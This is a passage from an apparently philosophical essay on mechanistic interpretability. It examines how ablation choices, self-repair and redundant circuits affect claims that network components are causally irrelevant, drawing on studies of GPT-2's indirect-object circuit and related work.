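Their example is a model that adds whole numbers and a coarser one that uses only multiples of 10. The coarse model rounds 17 and 25 down to 10 and 20 and gets 30. The true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, so the coarse model is off by 10. This happens whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. If all last digits are equally likely, that is 45% of the time, and the average error is 4.5. An earlier definition by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) uses the largest error instead of the average, which here is 10. If the inputs are always multiples of 10, the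 error is 0.

When the match is only approximate, how good it is depends partly on what the researcher expects to do with the model and how much error she can accept. A pragmatist thinks these considerations should decide what to leave out, and causal abstraction makes them explicit without settling them.

An exact abstraction may not be the best explanation. Suppose a trained network compares pairs correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as a match. The XNOR circuit then describes the network slightly inaccurately. We could make the description exact by adding the exception to the algorithm, but then the network's answer would no longer count as a mistake, because the algorithm would give the same answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we can say the network misrepresents the pair only if we give priority to the simpler, less accurate description. They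 suggest that the simpler description may also better predict what the network does elsewhere.

### Where circuits and causal scrubbing fit

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that most interpretability methods test some causal abstraction and differ in which high-level model they use. LIME's high-level model has only two variables, an input that leads to an output, so only changes to the input can test it.

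They treat ablation, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing as tests of a model with three variables: the input, whether the researcher has ablated the chosen components, and the output, which depends on the other two. For the indirect-object circuit, such a model might predict that the logit difference stays the same whether or not someone ablates the 118 heads outside the circuit. This is false as an exact claim, because ablating them lowers the difference by 13%. The model also leaves out how the heads in the circuit find and copy the right name. Wang and colleagues' account of that process is a much richer high-level model, and the evidence for it comes mainly from their patching experiments.

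Causal scrubbing comes closer to testing a rich model, because its replacements can depend on earlier ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call such replacements recursive interchange interventions. Causal scrubbing and interchange tests can catch different errors. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right, so it would never make the swap in the table above, which should turn a "no" into a "yes". An interchange test can check whether the answer changes as predicted. But it usually leaves components that don't correspond to anything in the algorithm running normally, as we did with the second hidden layer, while causal scrubbing scrambles whatever should be unimportant under the hypothesis.

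### Whether a network has causes

All of this treats a network as a system of causes and effects. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that this is strictly speaking a mistake, because a trained network is a mathematical function. Like other software, it is an abstract object, and abstract objects don't cause anything. Electrical events in a chip do cause other electrical events, but any number of computers can run the same network, and it isn't identical with any of them. People who ask why a network gave an output usually want to know about the function rather than the chip.

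Buijsman nevertheless keeps nearly all the tools of causal analysis. If the input or an internal value had been different, the output could have been different, and researchers can find out how by running the program. He goes through Woodward's conditions for an intervention and concludes that changes to a network can meet all of them once we delete the word "cause" from them. The mechanisms in a causal model amount to structural equations, which also remain usable.

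Buijsman's account loses the direction of explanation. A cause explains its effect and not the other way round, but a mathematical dependence can run both ways. Some tools calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, so it can be just as true that a different output would have required a particular different input. Buijsman restores the direction by appealing to the order in which a program runs, because on any computer the early steps come first and cannot depend on the later ones.

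Geiger, Harding and Icard treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, and require only that we can construe the computation causally. For a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, the variables could be the cells of the tape, and an intervention would hold a cell fixed so that the machine can't rewrite it. Programmers reason this way when they trace a bug to the line that caused it. In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond (2022) defends a similar attitude in neuroscience. He argues that computational explanations help scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that we don't need a metaphysics of computation to understand how.

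The dispute therefore matters little to someone who follows Woodward, since the same interventions give the same results under either description. It matters more to Strevens, who requires an explanation to follow the causal process that produced the event. If a network is purely mathematical, there is no such process, and he would have to apply his account to a computer running the network, with each activation standing for a physical state of the machine. An ablation changes those physical states, so he could still use the experiments, but they would reveal difference-makers in the running machine and not in the function it computes.

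## Whether removing a component shows that it is irrelevant

On Strevens's view, an explanation may omit an attention head only if the head makes no difference to the behaviour. Interpretability researchers test this by ablation, which replaces the head's output with zero, an average or a value from another input. Different replacements often give different results, partly because "this component does not matter" can mean several things.

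### What "does not matter" can mean

We can split a component's activation into its average value and a variation around that average, which depends on the input. Someone who says that the component does not matter to a behaviour may then mean that

- the network makes no use of the activation at all
- the network makes no use of its average value, which is the same for every input
- the activation carries no information about the current input that the behaviour uses.

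Zero ablation removes both the average and the variation of a component's output, so it is the natural test of the first claim. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes the variation, so it tests the third claim. If mean ablation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but zero ablation does not, the network was using the component's average, and the second claim is false. Resampling ablation also tests the third claim, but it replaces the component's output with one of its normal values, taken from a different input.

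Suppose component A outputs x, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, while component B outputs 5 on every input. The model adds the two, so its output is 6 or 4. If we measure the cost of an ablation as the average squared change in the output, we get:

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, always 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Setting B to zero lowers every output by 5, which gives a squared error of 25. Mean ablation and resampling replace B's 5 with another 5, so the output doesn't change. A has an average of 0, so zero and mean ablation both shift the output by 1, which gives a squared error of 1. Resampling gives A the right value half the time, with no error, and the wrong value the other half, which shifts the output by 2 and gives a squared error of 4, so its average squared error is 2.

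B is much more important than the other component according to zero ablation, but irrelevant according to the other two methods. All three results are correct. Removing B lowers the outputs from 6 and 4 to 1 and −1, so B helps to explain why the outputs are as high as they are, but not why they differ between the two inputs.

If a model simply adds a component's output to the rest, and that output has average μ and variance σ² (its average squared distance from μ), then the average squared change in the model's output is μ² + σ² under zero ablation, σ² under mean ablation and 2σ² under resampling. Mean ablation and resampling therefore always rank the components of such a model in the same order. In a real network, later components transform what they receive, so the two rankings can differ.

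### The case against zeros and averages

Redwood researchers designed causal scrubbing to use resampling because they saw three problems with the alternatives. One is that a component may never output zero or its average value. A's average is 0, for example, but A outputs only +1 or −1. The rest of the network never received such a value in training, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

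The model's response to ablation can also distort the measured performance in either direction. For example, a model that predicts a number may have a module that is unimportant on the data we are studying. Setting the module's output to its average, called mean ablation, may still make the model's predictions larger. If the model usually predicts too high on these data, its predictions get worse and the module looks useful. If it usually predicts too low, its predictions improve and the module looks harmful.

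Their remaining objection is that a network may depend on the variation that these methods remove. Suppose a model trained with dropout normally uses modules 1 and 2, but falls back on module 3 when dropout switches module 2 off. If module 2's output averages zero, both zero and mean ablation have the same effect as dropout. Module 3 takes over, performance hardly changes, and module 2 seems irrelevant. Resampling replaces module 2's output with a normal-looking value from another input, so the model keeps using module 2 and performs worse.

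### Lost information and false information

Resampling has its own weakness, which is that it can spoof information as well as delete it, a distinction Li and Janson (2024) draw in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. An ablation deletes information when the network no longer has access to what the component would have provided about the input. It spoofs when the replacement gives the network false information, or information that conflicts with the outputs of other components.

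In their example, a classifier receives one of two inputs, each with its own label, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and its loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

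Li and Janson propose replacing the component with whichever constant does the least damage. Write M(X, a) for the model's output on input *X* with the component set to *a*, and L for the difference between that output and the original one. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X))

No replacement chosen without regard to the current input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Even if a method draws its values at random, its loss is an average of the losses from constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. When the model is linear in the component and the loss is a squared distance, the best constant is the mean. Optimal ablation therefore gives a loss of 0 for B and 1 for A in the example above. Resampling gives a loss of 2 for A, and Li and Janson would attribute 1 of this to lost information and the other 1 to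 false information.

They compared the methods by separately ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs on the indirect-object task. They also tried taking the replacement activations from a matched sentence with different names, which they call counterfactual ablation. Because the matched sentence is otherwise nearly identical to the original, its activations should conflict less with those of other components, although they may contain some information about the original.

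| Replacement | Average cost (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with matched-sentence results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched sentence | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, substituting the optimal constant raised the loss 18% as much as resampling did and 33% as much as substituting the mean did. Li and Janson conclude that earlier methods mostly measured spoofing. If so, many components that look relevant under resampling provide little information that the task needs.

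The weak point of optimal ablation is that the researcher tunes the replacement to make the damaged network perform well. Li and Janson acknowledge that this could activate mechanisms the network had not been using for the task. They think a network is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. But networks sometimes compensate for lost components, so this is only partly reassuring. A small drop in performance shows that the network can perform nearly as well with a well-chosen constant in place of the component, but it may still have relied on the component before the ablation.

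### How far a circuit's score can move

When researchers test a whole circuit, they ablate everything outside it, so these differences can add up. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits for the indirect-object task under each ablation method. With circuits of 1,000 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with matched sentences, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampling. So a researcher could report that 1,000 connections explain the behaviour well or poorly, depending on what she replaced the others with.

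Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- at which token positions to intervene
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

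They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that made the same choices.

They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which originally retained 87% of the logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also kept to the circuit's token positions, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favour of the right name was larger in the circuit than in the full model. This variant worried them most because it best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Ignoring the token positions lowered the score. Resampling also lowered it, but the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.

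The result also depended on whether averaging or dividing came first. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, while the circuit scores 2 on both. If we average first and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit retains 80% of the full model's logit difference. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, we get 125%. Scores also varied greatly between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

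A circuit in Pythia 2.8B, another language model, shows how false information can affect a score. The task is to recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with their averages, it was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacements pointed to a wrong answer. Missing information alone can't explain a score below chance. This does not refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

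Miller and colleagues also explain why Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC, had done poorly with corrupted inputs on two tiny transformers whose workings were known. One of these transformers reports what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the network fails. Resampling puts the same positions back, so the connection seems unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues had treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as the right answer. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit needed under resampling, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all should use zeros, while one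 who takes that for granted and asks how it picks the right name should use averages.

One response is to agree on a convention. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods covering four tasks and five models, fixes the replacement for every input in advance. It pairs each question with set counterfactual inputs, such as the same multiple-choice question with its answers in a different order. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues agree that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For instance, in a task where the model must produce a name, a counterfactual that swaps one of the names for a random one tests whether the model can choose the right name over a random one, which is a different problem from producing the right name.

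The benchmark also separates two aims that researchers often combine under "faithfulness". With m as the logit difference, N as the full network, C as the circuit and ∅ as the network with everything ablated,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

so f is 1 when the circuit matches the network. One score is the area under f as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and it rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between f and 1, which penalises any departure from the network. A circuit that omits components working against the right answer might reach f = 1.2. This would improve its performance score and worsen its score for matching the network. Someone who wants to know what promotes a behaviour can use the performance score, but the causal relevance view needs the other one, since a component that hinders a behaviour makes a difference to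 it.

Fixed inputs and scores make methods comparable. On the benchmark, the best methods for finding circuits either estimate each component's effect from gradients or learn which connections to keep. But sharing a convention can't establish that its replacements are right for every question, and Mueller and colleagues say that no metric is perfect.

### When the network compensates

A relevant component could look irrelevant even if its replacement is perfectly neutral. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, but when we ablate it, later components add 0.9 more than before. We then measure a drop of only 0.1. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small are the best-known case.

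McGrath and colleagues, who described the Hydra effect, found compensation in models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation, as Wang and colleagues had suspected it might be. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

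They traced some of it to the normalisation step just before the logits. A head's output often makes the residual stream vector longer. Removing the head then shortens the vector, so the normalisation step scales it up, and every other contribution grows. This requires no spare circuit and no change in what later components do. The drop can therefore understate what the head contributed.

Researchers can look for self-repair by measuring a head's direct effect on the logits while holding later components at their original values. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, later components have compensated for the head's removal. Researchers can also ablate the suspected backups together with the head, as Wang and colleagues did in their completeness test.

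Self-repair can also make ablation give a different result from Strevens's procedure, which removes the statement about the head from a description of what actually happened. In an ordinary run the backups did not take over, so without that statement the description no longer entails the model's answer. The head therefore stays in his explanation even if ablating it changes nothing. A small ablation effect is good evidence of irrelevance in his sense only if nothing compensated for the ablation.

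### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state such conditions openly. They borrow the norm from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to give their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data support that claim. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the components under study must account for all the causal pathways, patching must not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric must capture the property of interest. Self-repair violates the second assumption, and the size of a patching effect doesn't show whether that assumption holds.

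Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions behind it, and three more did so with caveats. Only two clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were mainly critiques of methods. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section, and 19 to 26 substituted scores for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

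These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. For the other 30, the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions would not appear even if the paper had one. They agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for just 57% of the papers. The ten-paper audit records no attempt at falsification in Wang and colleagues' study, although that study's completeness test searched for and found sets of heads on which the circuit failed. Lin and Liu say that their counts don't estimate how common the problem is in the field. Their argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts, because Miller and colleagues' results already show how much a reader needs to know about a test to interpret its score.

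### When two ablations disagree

A supporter of the causal relevance view can often accept both results, because the ablations tested different contrasts. Component B affects whether the output is 6 or 1, but not whether it is 6 or 4. The researcher has to specify which contrast she is explaining before she can call B irrelevant.

Irrelevance is harder to judge when both ablations are supposed to test the same claim. Suppose a head fails resampling but passes optimal ablation. The behaviour survives replacing the head's output with a well-chosen constant, but not with every value the head normally produces. Strevens could drop the details of the output but keep the head in the explanation, saying only that its output does not point to a wrong answer. Someone who reported only the optimal ablation might have left the head out.

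For a pragmatist, the choice of replacement value depends on what she plans to do. An engineer who wants to delete heads to reduce the compute a model needs can replace them with any constant, so optimal ablation measures what she needs to know. An auditor who suspects that a head passes on a harmful signal from some inputs would learn more by inserting the head's real activations from those inputs. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the same head and both be right, provided that each says what she tested.

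On the causal abstraction view, each ablation is an intervention whose result a good high-level model should predict. "The output is x + 5" predicts all six results in the table. "The output depends only on A" is correct for the mean and resampling results but not for the 25 from zero ablation, so anyone who proposes it must either exclude that intervention or add B to the model. Ablations that give different results therefore help to show what a high-level model is missing. For the indirect-object task, an account that covered ablations of the name movers would have to include the backup heads and predict how much of the lost effect they restore.

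## Whether a behaviour has a single minimal explanation

A network can contain several sets of components that each reproduce the same behaviour and stop doing so if any component is removed from the set. Two researchers who study that behaviour in the same way could therefore arrive at different minimal explanations, which should not happen if a good explanation contains exactly the factors that make a difference. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this an example of the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, and considers it perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

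### Two copies of one bit

Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Components a and b each copy x, and the network outputs max(a, b), which always equals x. If we set a to 0, the output is max(0, b), which is still x, and the same holds if we set b to 0. Under zero ablation, either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary. The behaviour therefore has two minimal explanations, {a} and {b}, and we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one because they are the same size.

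If we now replace a with its value on another random input, the output is wrong when x is 0 and the other input is 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Resampling b has the same effect. A researcher who wants the output to be right every time must keep both copies, so {a, b} is the only minimal explanation.

Zero-ablating one copy leaves the output unchanged here because the network outputs the larger of the two bits, and the intact copy is never less than 0. If the network output the smaller bit instead, setting one copy to 0 would give the wrong answer on half the inputs, while setting it to 1 would do no harm.

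*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the disagreement also occurs in pre-trained language models, where zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons. Redundancy of this kind is also common enough to matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work which found that, while the language model Llama-2 7B reasoned step by step, several parallel pathways wrote the answer at the same time.

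### Overdetermination

Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. For example, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one child had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw was a cause, which is hard to believe.

Strevens's *Mackie Remixed* builds on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account, in which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect, even if other sets are also sufficient. When two thrown rocks break a bottle, either rock, together with its speed and the bottle's fragility, entails that the bottle breaks. Without the rock, the remaining conditions in that set don't entail the breaking. Both throws therefore made a difference, although a complete derivation can leave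 out either one.

Strevens's procedure, applied to the two copies, yields two minimal derivations when x is 1 and one when x is 0. When x is 1, "a outputs 1" and "b outputs 1" each entail on their own that the output is 1. When x is 0, the output is 0 only if both copies output 0, so the derivation needs both. This is also why resampling one copy causes errors only when x is 0.

Strevens can therefore give a single list of difference-makers, a and b, without giving a single minimal explanation. This means a minimal circuit doesn't show that the components it omits make no difference. A researcher who reports {a} has a correct derivation for inputs where x is 1, but she would be wrong to add that b makes no difference.

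He could also loosen the statement to "at least one of a and b outputs 1". This is less specific than either original and restores a single explanation for the case where x is 1. His cohesion requirement would probably allow the looser statement because the two copies work in the same way, unlike recalling the answer to a sum and calculating it.

### Trying every candidate

Two researchers may find different circuits for the same behaviour because one of them searched badly. Méloux and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by studying small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could list every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that they usually found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

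Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that the result covers both of the main ways researchers look for explanations. Some work from the bottom up, finding a circuit and then working out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did. Others work from the top down, proposing an algorithm and then looking for a place in the network that matches it, as in distributed alignment search. Neither approach led to a unique answer, since one algorithm could fit several circuits and one circuit could fit several algorithms.

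The two copies show how a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. Because a and b always have the same value, "output 1 if either copy is 1" and "output 1 if both copies are 1" describe the circuit {a, b} equally well on every input. Only an intervention that gives the copies different values can distinguish the two descriptions. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives an output of 1, so the first description is right.

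There is a general reason to expect the same in large networks as in toy ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to one task. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the size of the network, and each circuit adds up its components' contributions to produce an output. With so many circuits, some very different ones are bound to have nearly the same sum. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, the small differences between those sums don't change the prediction.

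This proof shows that alternatives exist, but not that a researcher would find them or take them seriously. Two subsets whose sums agree by coincidence may share no describable mechanism, and one of them may have none at all. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* provides a more direct measurement. It tests every subset of a group of neurons of the kind that a study would normally report, in models from three families answering ordinary questions. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

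This measurement doesn't contradict the counting argument, though that argument would lead us to expect the opposite, since a wider margin can hide larger differences. The argument is about subsets of a whole network's connections, while the measurement is about subsets of one group of neurons.

The choice of units also affects how well circuits for the same task agree and how specific they are to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first using whole heads and MLPs as units and then using individual MLP neurons. With the larger units, different circuits for the same task agreed well, but ablating one task's circuit reduced accuracy on another task by about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron-level circuits were more specific to their tasks but agreed much less with each other. A researcher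 could therefore get a nearly unique circuit by using large units, but much of it would consist of components that the model also uses for other tasks.

### Testing the published circuits

Many circuits in the literature are not minimal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al.) applied three strict statistical tests to six known circuits. Two came from small transformers programmed by hand, and the other four were discovered in trained models.

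The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. Under the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit had to outperform the full model between 40% and 60% of the time. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. If it is, some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.

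The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit doesn't need. To decide how small an effect counts as nothing, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, which they assumed contributes nothing, then removed one of the new connections and measured the change. They repeated this up to 10,000 times. A connection in the original circuit counted as unnecessary if removing it did not have a significantly larger effect than removing the random ones.

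Both hand-programmed circuits passed all three tests, but none of the four discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. The circuit for induction, the continuation of repeated patterns, passed the other two tests, and the circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. Both of these came from toy transformers. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit and the circuit for choosing a later year failed all three tests.

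Shi and colleagues then removed connections from the failed circuits, starting with the least important. The later-year circuit could lose about half of its connections, and the indirect-object circuit about 20%, without becoming less faithful. Shi and colleagues did not conclude that these circuits are arbitrary, because both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

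The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so under zero ablation it would mark both copies, a and b, as unnecessary, although the circuit needs one of them. Removing 20% of the connections together gives better evidence that a circuit contains superfluous parts, but the remaining 80% may be only one of several smaller circuits that would have worked as well. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not study how often those tests would miss a real difference.

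### Four kinds of minimality

Researchers can mean several things when they call a circuit minimal. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four and illustrate them with a tiny network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components output

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

where ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕. Anything combined with itself this way gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on every input when we leave out the other components.

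| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ fails if we remove any one of the three, but still works if we remove both v₂ and v₃. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ needs both components, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither component can produce x₂ alone.

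Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 are faithful and five are subset-minimal. One of the five is v₁ by itself, and the others pair v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses the term "necessary circuit" for the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. Here that set is empty, so keeping only the components common to every minimal explanation would leave no components at all.

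On this network, a search that removes components one at a time would drop v₆ and then stop, because removing any other single component changes the output. It would return a circuit of five components when one is enough. ACDC also removes connections individually, so it could fail in the same way.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues show that searching directly for the smallest faithful circuit is generally infeasible. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, with individual neurons as the units. Even for a single input, deciding whether some circuit below a given size reproduces the network's output is NP-hard. No known algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow. For many of the circuit-finding problems they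 studied, the results also rule out efficient algorithms guaranteed to find a circuit close to the smallest size.

These results are about the worst case, and trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree and often find unfaithful circuits.

Weaker kinds of minimal circuit take much less computation to find. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, a researcher can put the components in any order and imagine removing them one after another. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so faithfulness must fail at some step, and she can find such a step by repeatedly halving the range. This would take about 15 tests for the roughly 32,000 connections that ACDC searched in GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues' method for finding a locally minimal circuit needs a number of tests that can grow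 with the square of the number of components, which would mean around a billion tests here.

Hadad and colleagues call a standard of faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Under such a standard, the simple search, which removes components one at a time, always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the small network above, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ with v₂ is not. It seems not to be monotonic in the indirect-object circuit either, where Shi and colleagues found that it went up and down as they removed connections. They suggest that the negative name movers are one reason.

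To guarantee monotonicity, Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to stay faithful across a continuous range of inputs, and for every value the omitted components could take on inputs from a range at least as wide. They also assume that mixing activations from two inputs always gives a state that the network could produce on some input. Redundant components break this assumption. Our two copies always agree, so no input produces a state with a at 0 and b at 1.

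They tested their methods on small image classifiers, using verification software, which proves properties of networks. On handwritten digits, circuits found by an ordinary search averaged 12.6 neurons, and only 19% of them stayed faithful throughout a small region around the inputs. Circuits found with verification averaged 15.8 neurons and all stayed faithful, but each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for the ordinary search. Current verification software can't handle the largest models.

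In some runs, they could also prove that a circuit was the smallest possible. But two circuits can tie for smallest, as {a} and {b} do under zero ablation, so this proof wouldn't show that a behaviour has only one minimal explanation.

### When two explanations count as the same

The circuits {a} and {b} differ only in which copy they use. We might reasonably say that they give the same explanation, that the network copies x to the output. To defend this, we need a criterion for when two explanations are the same.

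Sun and Toneva propose a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. In their terms, a model implements an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if the same models implement both. They measure approximate equivalence by the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. They compare whole families of circuits because, given Méloux and colleagues' result, they consider comparisons between individual circuits ill-defined.

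Their method can compare two models without first interpreting either. It makes variants of each model by changing components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then measures how well a linear map can translate one model's activations into another's. The score is near 1 if a model is no closer to its own variants than to the second model, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variants.

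Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 versions of each. Versions of the same solution scored high when compared with each other. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting solutions, so the score also reflected how much two methods differed.

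Earlier studies of the indirect-object task had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The similarity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

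The criterion still leaves a choice of level of abstraction, and Sun and Toneva accept that interpretations are always relative to one. If an interpretation describes only inputs and outputs, every model with the right outputs implements it, so all explanations of the behaviour become equivalent. If it describes the whole network, almost no other model implements it. In Hadad and colleagues' example, v₁ and the pair v₂, v₄ are the same at a level that mentions only x₂ and the output. They differ at any level that includes x₁, because the pair brings in x₁ and cancels it out.

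The method also depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, because it creates variants by changing those components. Once a researcher has decided which components are irrelevant, the method can show that two models work alike, but it can't justify that decision.

### What the alternatives leave standing

A defender of the causal relevance view can say that several circuits may implement one algorithm, and that only the algorithm has to be unique. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* supports this, since different heads took over a function during training while the algorithm stayed the same. This reply works for the two copies, but it changes what a researcher may claim after a successful ablation. If a second circuit is found, "GPT-2 finds the repeated name and copies the other one" may still be true, but "the other 118 heads do not matter" is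 false if some of them belong to that circuit. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms as well as several circuits, so explaining a behaviour by its algorithm doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either.

Pluralists already expected more than one good explanation, and they can often choose one according to their purpose. Someone who wants a smaller network that does the same job can keep a and discard b. Someone who wants to stop the behaviour has to disable both, because either copy can sustain it alone. Hadad and colleagues call a group like {a, b} a blocking set, since every faithful circuit must contain at least one of its members. They prove that, under a monotonic standard, a smallest set containing at least one member of every blocking set is also a smallest faithful circuit. The two purposes therefore require different lists, but the facts about the network determine both.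 Purpose is less help in choosing between {a} and {b}, since either is equally good for the smaller network. A pluralist can pick either at random, provided that she doesn't then describe the other as irrelevant.

Causal abstraction requires a causal reason for each exclusion. A model that contains only a predicts that changing b will never affect the output, which is false when x is 0 and we set b to 1. We can instead group both copies into one variable, B = max(a, b), and say that the output equals B. This is exact for all four combinations of a and b, including the two that never occur naturally, and it treats the copies alike. It also explains why zero ablation and resampling give different results. Setting one copy to 0 leaves B unchanged, while resampling it can change B from 0 to 1.

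Grouping works well here because both components do the same simple thing. But the counting argument suggests that a large model could have thousands of overlapping alternative subsets, and a variable that covers them all may include most of the network. The description would then be unique, though a person might not be able to say what the variable represents.

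## How much unexplained behaviour can be called irrelevant

A circuit rarely reproduces a model's behaviour exactly. Wang and colleagues' circuit loses 13% of the logit difference, and Redwood Research's hypotheses about parentheses and induction recover 72% and 86% of performance. Strevens lets an explanation omit a factor only if the behaviour still follows without it. The unexplained part could be noise that no explanation needs to describe, or a mechanism that nobody has found.

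### When the remainder is noise

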